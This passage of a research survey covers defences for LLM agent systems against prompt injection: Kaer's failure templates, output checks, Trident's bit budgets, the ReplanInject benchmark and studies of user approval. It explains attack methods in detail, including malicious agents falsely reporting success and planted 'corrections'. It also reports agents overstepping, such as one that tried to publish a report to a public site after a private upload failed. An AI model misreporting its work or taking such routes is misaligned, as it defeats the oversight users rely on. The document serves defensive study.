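| End the task early | 0% | 0% | 59% | 70% |
| Have a planned agent left out | 0% | 0% | 80% | 54% |
| Skip work without anyone noticing | 34% | 31% | 17% | 0% |

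The templates helped most when the attacker wanted to add a harmful step, such as locking the database. ControlValve did even better against such attacks because it checks the instructions that agents receive. But its rules don't cover steps that the orchestrator leaves out, so attacks that ended a task early or dropped an agent often succeeded against it. Both versions of Kaer stopped all of those attacks, which suggests that some part of its design other than the templates blocks them.

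In the main experiment, the malicious agent could choose whether to report success or failure. Mallick and colleagues also tested it always reporting success and always reporting failure. When it always reported success, the two versions of Kaer performed almost identically, as expected, since they treat successful output the same way. When it always reported failure, about twice as many attacks succeeded against the free-text version with Sol and Terra, while Kaer had its lowest attack success rates with all three models.

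The DeepSeek results are harder to interpret because in nearly half of the always-failure runs against the free-text version, the planner didn't use the file-reading agent, so the attack never started. These runs count as secure even though no defence stopped an attack.

### Attacks that still succeed

Most of the attacks that succeeded against Kaer avoided replanning. The malicious agent reported success and put an instruction in its output, which the orchestrator passed to the next agent that needed it. That agent, often the one that writes code, followed the instruction using its own permissions. This is ordinary indirect prompt injection of a worker, and the failure templates don't affect it. With DeepSeek, attacks of this kind that ran a malicious script succeeded in more than half of runs.

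A false report can also influence the planner without any injected text. When the malicious agent claimed to lack a capability, the planner reasonably gave the subtask to an agent that had it, as the attacker wanted. The templates limit what an agent can report but don't ensure that the report is true. The harm may be small in this case, because the new agent must still satisfy the four conditions, and an honest agent that lacked the capability could have prompted the same repair.

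The most effective attack with Sol and Terra was for the malicious agent to skip its work and report success with a message such as "Done". Later agents then carried on with missing or useless input. Kaer replans only after a reported failure, so it did not change the plan. Magentic-One's orchestrator reads every reply, and with these two models it detected the missing work every time. Shielding the planner from agents' output therefore made Kaer less secure against this attack than the undefended system.

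### Checking reports of success

Honest agents also report success when they have failed. This partly explains Kaer's low utility with DeepSeek, where most failed benign runs produced a wrong result. In about a third of those runs, every agent had reported success, for example after producing an incomplete list of failing tests. Magentic-One completed most of the same tasks because its orchestrator could detect that the output was wrong.

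Mallick and colleagues therefore added an output check. Each time an agent reports success, a language model reads the user's task and the agent's instruction, inputs and output. The model either accepts the output or rejects it by choosing from the existing failure templates. A rejection counts as a failure and starts a repair. A malicious output might manipulate this model, but the planner would still receive only templates that the agent could have reported itself.

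The researchers tested the check against a malicious agent that always reported success. The number of successful attacks fell to about a quarter with Sol and Terra, and to about a sixth with DeepSeek. These results aren't directly comparable with those from the main experiment, where the attacker could also report failure. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the check rejected the malicious agent's output and the planner reassigned the work to the agent the attacker had named.

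The check hardly changed utility with Sol and Terra. With DeepSeek, completed benign runs rose from 29 to 38 out of 70, the same number as with ControlValve.

Using a model to check for false success may be unreliable. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five models to tell real successes from false ones in customer-service tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The models tended to accept confident claims of completion. They were older than those in Kaer and had to judge whole conversations, which is harder than judging one subtask. But an agent that answers "Done" when asked for a file's contents is easier to catch than one that invents plausible contents.

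Some of the checking doesn't need a model. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* first tested a monitor that asked a model whether an agent's answer was made up, but the monitor rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 times). The paper's second monitor used code to check whether the values in an answer appeared in any tool result, and it also gave agents advice after an error. It reduced made-up answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with a fault. It helped much less when a tool returned only part of the data (38.3% to 32.1%), because an answer based on incomplete data still matches what the tool returned.

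### Facts that a template cannot carry

Kaer solved the same eight tasks with Sol as with Terra and rarely completed the other six.

| Obstacle | Kaer | Kaer with free text | ControlValve | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent or tool | 92% | 96% | 48% | 96% |
| Unknown steps | 44% | 64% | 44% | 80% |
| Unknown data | 55% | 60% | 75% | 100% |

Kaer handled unreliable tools almost as well as Magentic-One, usually by rerunning the subtask. A template is enough in such cases because the planner already has everything else it needs to choose a repair. When an agent lacked a capability or an input, the planner could often find another agent in the registry or add a step to fetch the missing input. In tasks with unknown steps or data, these repairs worked about half the time with Sol.

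Most of the unsolved tasks depended on a fact that an agent discovered during the run, such as where the data was. One Cintra task is to find a company's quarterly revenue, which appears only on a web page for investors. An agent searching local files can report that it didn't find the figure, but even if it finds a note mentioning the web page, it has no template for telling the planner. The planner has to guess where to look next, and if it guesses wrong, the agents may report the same failure until the repair budget runs out. When Mallick and colleagues let agents name the location in free text, the planner could complete such tasks.

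The sales agent avoids this problem because its planner doesn't need the new address. The planner only has to infer that the documentation probably contains one, and then the agents can pass it along. Kaer has more difficulty when the fact determines which agent or step should come next.

Jacob and colleagues found a similar drawback when they let a planner read only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list. Their shopping and calendar agents lost no utility, but the share of bugs their bug-fixing agent repaired fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. They attribute the drop to important details that bug reports give in ordinary language, which the planner could not read. Kaer's templates are even more restrictive, since they cannot include a line number or a wait time in seconds.

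More templates might help with common cases but wouldn't solve every task. In one Cintra task, the user wants a summary of customer complaints from both a mailbox and a database. With all three models, the first plan left out some of the sources. Each agent did what its instruction required and reported success, so replanning never started.

### An attacker who knows the design

An attacker who knows the templates and their suggested repairs could choose false reports to make a repair that helps the attack more likely. For example, a malicious agent might do this to get access to other agents' outputs. Mallick and colleagues argue that Kaer constrains such an attacker but doesn't stop it, reasoning from its design rather than from an experiment.

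The attacker can decide when its subtask fails and which conditions it reports, but it cannot see the whole plan or write to the planner. Each failure uses part of the repair budget, and the planner may end the attack by giving the subtask to another agent. The attacker can gain only outputs from earlier subtasks that the agent policies let it receive. If those policies let every agent receive every other agent's output, the third validity condition gives no protection against this attack.

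The templates also limit how much information a false report can carry. One failure can deliver any combination of the 13 templates, so it gives the planner at most

$\log_2(2^{13} - 1) < 13$ bits.

With a repair budget of $B$, the failures that lead to repairs carry fewer than $13B$ bits in total. That is too little for a detailed instruction, but a single well-chosen template can still get a subtask reassigned.

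An attacker who only wants to stop the task may need even less. If a malicious agent keeps reporting failure and the planner keeps using that agent, the budget runs out and the user gets nothing. None of Cintra's 14 objectives counts this outcome as a successful attack.

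## Limits on feedback to the planner, and user approval

Kaer's planner receives the type of failure that occurred but cannot send follow-up questions. *Trident* (November 2026) presents a system of the same name that allows such questions but limits the total information the answers can carry over a task. When the rules neither permit nor forbid an action, Trident requests the user's approval, so its protection depends partly on how carefully people read these requests.

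### Separating the plan, the data and the rules

Trident uses three language models. The planner chooses tool calls but never reads untrusted text. A data model reads that text but has no tools. A policy model writes the rules for the task before the agent reads any untrusted data. A reference monitor checks the output of all three.

In the paper's main example, the user's manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email containing an invoice and requests about a team event. The user asks the agent to deal with the requests, pay from the team account and tell Jane when everything is done. The agent cannot fix its plan before reading the email, because the steps depend on the email's contents.

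An administrator writes a root policy for all tasks, which here allows payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors in the company's records. The policy model uses the user's request to write a narrower ceiling for this task, which allows one payment and messages to Jane and one vendor contact. It can also select templates, which are rules with a blank to fill in later. The payment template allows one payment, only to an account from a vendor's record. Once the agent has looked up the caterer, the monitor fills in the account number without using a model.

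If an attacker adds new bank details to the email, the monitor blocks payment to that account because the account number didn't come from a vendor record. The attacker might still get the agent to pay the wrong vendor among the three, or to pay too much, up to the limit.

Progent's rules also change during a task, but the model that rewrites them reads tool results. Trident's policy model reads neither tool results nor the monitor's refusals, so an attacker cannot influence the rules by making a step fail. The same restriction means that a legitimate action the rules don't cover may need the user's approval.

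### Charging for answers

The planner sees variables in place of untrusted data. To learn something about a variable's contents, it sends the data model a question and specifies the form of the answer. The planner may read the answer only if that form allows a fixed, finite set of values. The monitor counts each answer the planner may read against an influence budget, $\beta$. An answer with $n$ possible values uses $\log_2 n$ bits of the budget, whichever value is returned.

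| What the planner asks for | What it may read | Charge in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a condition holds | Yes or no | $1$ |
| One of $k$ categories | The category | $\log_2 k$ |
| One of $n$ candidates | The candidate, or "none" | $\log_2(n+1)$ |
| A count of at most $N$ | The number | $\log_2(N+1)$ |
| An extracted value or a draft text | Only a variable name | $0$ |

A second budget, $\sigma$, covers feedback about success and failure. After each question or tool call, the planner receives only "OK" or "FAIL". The monitor deducts one bit for this feedback whenever the outcome could depend on data the planner hasn't received. It reserves the bit before it checks anything, so the size of the deduction reveals nothing. If too little of the budget remains, the action doesn't run.

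When a tool call returns "FAIL", the monitor or the user has refused it. Trident's formal model assumes that every permitted call succeeds, so an outside server's error has to come back as an ordinary result. The sales agent's planner would presumably receive the "410 Gone" reply as a variable and query it for the kind of error. Choosing among eight kinds would use three bits, and the new address would stay in a variable.

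The budgets also let Trident avoid label creep. Labels still apply to the values in a tool call, but the monitor counts bits instead of giving the planner's decisions the label of every answer the planner has read.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the planner asks whether the caterer's email contains an invoice and which of the three vendors sent it. Three of its actions also return a charged "OK" or "FAIL". The attacker can influence at most

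$2 \times 3 \times 2^3 = 48$

combinations of replies. The charges are $1 + \log_2 3 \approx 2.58$ bits of influence and 3 bits of feedback, and $2^{1 + \log_2 3 + 3}$ is also 48.

The general theorem is that an attacker can select among at most

$\lfloor 2^{\beta+\sigma} \rfloor$

observable traces. A trace records the planner's proposals, the replies it reads and the calls that run, but not the contents of variables. Two runs that pay different hidden amounts to the same account can therefore have the same trace.

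The proof treats the possible runs as a tree that branches at each charged reply. If a reply has $d$ possible values, its charge $c$ is at least $\log_2 d$, so $d \leq 2^c$. If $r$ bits remain before the reply, each branch has $r - c$ bits left. By induction, each branch leads to at most $2^{r-c}$ complete runs, so the total is at most $d \cdot 2^{r-c} \leq 2^r$. The true number can be well below this limit. In one example with 3 bits of influence and 2 bits of feedback, the limit is 32 but the tree has 10 complete runs.

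The count compares runs with the same task, the same root policy, the same random choices by the models and the same decisions by the user. It also depends on several assumptions:

- Each model reads only what the design gives it, every tool call passes through the monitor, and the planner cannot learn anything from timing.
- Tools accurately declare what they read and change, and the monitor keeps track of what each stored value depends on.
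- The root policy stays the same during the task, and both the user and the approval screen are trustworthy.
- Calls run one at a time, and every permitted call succeeds.

None of the assumptions requires a language model to behave well. A second theorem guarantees that every call passes the root policy, even one the user has approved. The researchers checked both proofs in Lean and separately verified parts of the monitor's code, but not the complete program.

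### How loose the bound becomes

With both budgets at zero, an attacker cannot change the trace, much as with a fixed plan. Useful work takes many more bits. On ReplanInject, the benchmark built for Trident, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. The lowest figures add up to 24 bits, or about 17 million possible traces, and the highest add up to 36 bits, or about 69 billion.

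Many of these bits have little to do with important decisions. In one run, the agent had to choose between two suppliers' offers and pay the winner. It used 2 bits to learn whether each supplier could meet the deadline and 2.8 bits to find the right supplier among six past payments. It used another 6 bits to learn how many records the reply to the payment contained.

All traces must satisfy the root policy, so a large number of them doesn't mean that any is harmful. The researchers acknowledge that a small number doesn't guarantee safety, because branch steering needs only one yes-or-no answer. They also point out that the budgets don't limit what hidden values contain, so an attacker can supply a false amount without using up any budget.

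In the main experiments, the researchers set both budgets too high to have any effect. They attribute the protection they measured to the policy, user review and hiding the text. To estimate the effect of tighter budgets, they reanalyzed the recorded runs, counting any run that had used more than 32 bits of either kind as a failure. With GPT-4.1, utility under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and the attack success rate with every request approved fell from 4.1% to 3.1%. The other three models lost 8 to 15 percentage points of utility. These figures are only estimates because a planner that knew it had a tight budget might have asked different questions.

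### The ReplanInject benchmark

ReplanInject has 45 tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. In 22 of them, the user names the action, but outside content determines whether a condition is met or which option to choose. In another 18, such as the caterer's email task, the content determines which actions to take. In three, the user says only where to look, as in "do what this email says", and in the remaining two, the user specifies everything.

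Each task has two attacker goals. The attacker controls part of the content the agent must read and plants text there in one of four forms: a continuation in the original writer's voice, a false notice from the platform, a false access error with a harmful recovery step, or a request to change the agent's permissions. That makes 360 attacked runs, which the researchers repeated three times. The main results combine the four forms, so they don't show how well false errors work on their own.

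The table covers the two models on which the researchers tested every system. They calculated attack success twice, once assuming that the user grants every request and once assuming that an attentive user rejects any request that shows the attacker's call.

| System | Utility under attack, GPT-4.1 | Utility under attack, Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success, all requests granted (GPT-4.1 / Sonnet 4.5) | Attack success, attentive user (GPT-4.1 / Sonnet 4.5) |
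|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% / 12.9% | – |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% | – |
| Progent | 35.4% | 55.7% | 33.1% / 7.0% | 11.9% / 5.8% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% | – |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% / 6.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% / 3.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

CaMeL's fixed plans and FIDES's strict labels stopped nearly every attack but left most tasks unfinished. In nearly half of CaMeL's runs with GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. Progent completed more tasks, but many attacks succeeded even with an attentive user. It asks the user to approve changes to its rules, and an attacker's call sometimes ran without appearing in any of these requests.

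With Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more tasks than Trident. Its advantage came from the 18 tasks where the actions to take depend on the content, and it asked the user about twice per run on those. On the other 27 tasks, the two were almost equal (88.6% for FIDES and 89.5% for Trident). In 90% of FIDES runs with this model, the planner read free text from untrusted sources, and after that only the user could stop an attack. In Trident, the root policy still applies after an approval. When the user would grant at most one request per run, Trident did slightly better (57.3% compared with 54.7%).

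The researchers read the records of 48 failed Trident runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed text it couldn't read. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the data model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped too early. A stronger model might therefore complete many more of these tasks without any change to the design. Trident also costs 3.8 times as much as Progent with GPT-4.1.

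### Teams of agents and newer models

The researchers also tested Trident on a coordinator that delegates work to specialist agents, a design closer to Magentic-One and Kaer. When every request was granted, attacks succeeded in 1.1% of runs with Trident and 36.7% without a defence. The specialists' reports carried planted text to the coordinator in 17 of 90 attacked runs without a defence. With Trident, one of 90 runs was flagged for this, but the matching words were booking dates from the user's own request. The researchers ran only one round of these tests, using GPT-4.1, and every attack was a false platform notice.

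The researchers left out the newest models because attacks on them would succeed too rarely to show what a defence adds. Even Sonnet 4.5, with no defence, resisted every AgentDojo attack.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that compares newer models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Without extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models at the time and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who targeted the newer ones might succeed more often. The results suggest that some current models need much less protection than GPT-4.1, while others still need a good deal.

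### When the attacker's request looks like the user's

No ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident when the user was attentive. When the user granted every request, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Real users will fall between these two cases.

Trident made about one approval request per attacked run (0.91 to 1.25), and Progent made 1.17 to 3.29. Most of Trident's requests were for actions the task needed, and only 5.7% to 8.8% showed the attacker's call, so a user might get used to approving requests.

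When every request was granted, 148 of the 175 successful attacks across the four models came from tasks where the content decides which actions to take. If a caterer's email contains four genuine requests and an attacker adds a fifth, the fifth looks like part of the task. On the three tasks where the user says only where to look, the success rate was 13.9% to 27.8%. The researchers argue that no policy can always separate the user's intent from the attacker's in such cases, because the user has asked the agent to obey the text.

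They also tested attacks designed specifically against Trident. The most effective presented the attacker's value as a correction to something the user had asked for, so the user would see an expected action with one wrong detail. When every approval request was granted, this attack succeeded in 10.0% of runs, always through a request that showed the false value. Another attack tried to overwhelm the user with approval requests but did not increase their number.

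Xiang and colleagues consider ambiguity a more basic reason to involve people than high risk. If a user asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, the word might mean those with a deadline within 24 hours or those with a particular label. Even a perfect model couldn't tell which from the request alone. They suggest asking the user to clarify at the start of a task, and learning the user's preferences over time as a new human assistant would. Asking early is also safer, because the agent hasn't read any untrusted data yet. But the agent can't ask in advance about a choice that only becomes apparent when a step fails.

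### Measuring how often an agent needs the user

Tests of defences usually report how many tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these figures miss a benefit of strict rules, which is that the agent can act alone whenever an action satisfies them. They propose two measures. Let $v_i$ be the number of calls in task $i$ that break a rule and so need the user's approval. Then

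$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i \text{ completed}} v_i$

is the total number of approvals over all completed tasks (HITL stands for "human in the loop"), and

$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : \text{task } i \text{ is completed and } v_i \leq k \,\}\bigr|$

is the share of the $n$ tasks that the agent completes with at most $k$ approvals each. TCR@0 is the share it completes entirely alone.

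Kolluri and colleagues also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner is given the rules and the current labels. Before the planner opens a variable, it must give a reason for needing the contents and list the calls likely to follow. It can also prompt the user to endorse the contents, which marks them as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

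The table gives results on AgentDojo without attacks. The basic agent asks before every action with real consequences.

| Model | Agent | Completed alone (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited approvals | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 28.0% | 72.2% | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
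| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed less than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES and completed about as many tasks. With GPT-4o it needed three times as many, so planning around the rules seems to require a capable model. HITL load also excludes approval requests made during tasks that the agent fails. Kolluri and colleagues reason that a user would stop an agent that kept attempting forbidden actions.

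Fewer approval requests don't necessarily make an agent safer. These measures assume the user will stop any attack that reaches an approval request, and an endorsement gives an attacker more than a single approval does. If the sales agent's user approves one request to a new address, only that request goes through, whereas endorsing a documentation page that an attacker has edited makes the planner treat the whole page as trusted text, and its later calls need no approval. Trident's approvals are narrower, because each covers one exact call and the only feedback to the planner is whether the call ran.

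### How carefully people review requests

*Trident* estimates that if users wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that show the attacker's call, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. Studies of real reviewers suggest an error rate much higher than one in ten.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to promote its auto mode, in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. That model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer would. Even so, if users missed as many dangerous requests as the testers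 did, Trident's results would be close to those it gets when every request is granted.

Weak user review has also contributed to damage outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that it had played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making its effects clear.

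People may also fail to notice that an agent is misleading them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. The warnings that worked best interrupted the participants and were easy to check.

Users find it especially hard to refuse requests that fit the task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes did more than they had asked. The study involved no attacker. Participants who were asked to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, but 30 of 34 let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Only 7 let it announce the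 trip publicly. A workaround proposed after a failed step would probably resemble the phone call, since it would also serve the user's goal.

Setting rules beforehand didn't stop users from approving actions they hadn't asked for. Participants in another group in Yan's study each set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Of the group's 140 rules, 114 were "ask me". These participants saw fewer approval requests than the group that reviewed everything, but they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were shown, compared with 40% in the other group.

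### Asking about plans and consequences

Reviewers may pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of the rejected plans were probably just poor solutions, so the figures don't show that people would spot a dangerous one. They still give some support to designs like Magentic-UI, which asks the user to approve each revised plan.

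The information shown in a request also affects what users approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested requests where an action was harmless alone but unsafe after earlier ones. Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions with a conventional request, 32.5% with a log of the earlier steps, and 24.2% with the same facts organized around the consequences. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate actions fell only from 91.7% with the conventional request to 85.8% with the one organized around consequences.

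That kind of context would help users when an agent changes course after a failure. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Someone who saw only a request to upload a report might have approved it, but the risk is obvious to anyone who knows that the first upload failed and that the destination changed from private to public.

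Refusing one route may not stop the agent from trying another. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit those refusals were meant to set. Trident's root policy partly addresses this problem by applying the same limits to every new route, but the user still has to judge each new request within those limits separately.

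For the sales agent, a useful approval request would show the old and new addresses together, explain that the old one had stopped working, and state whether the new server is on the company's list of known billing servers. The user could check that quickly. Without such a list, the user would have trouble telling a genuine address from a planted one, as would the judge that Xiang and colleagues propose, because either could come from the documentation.
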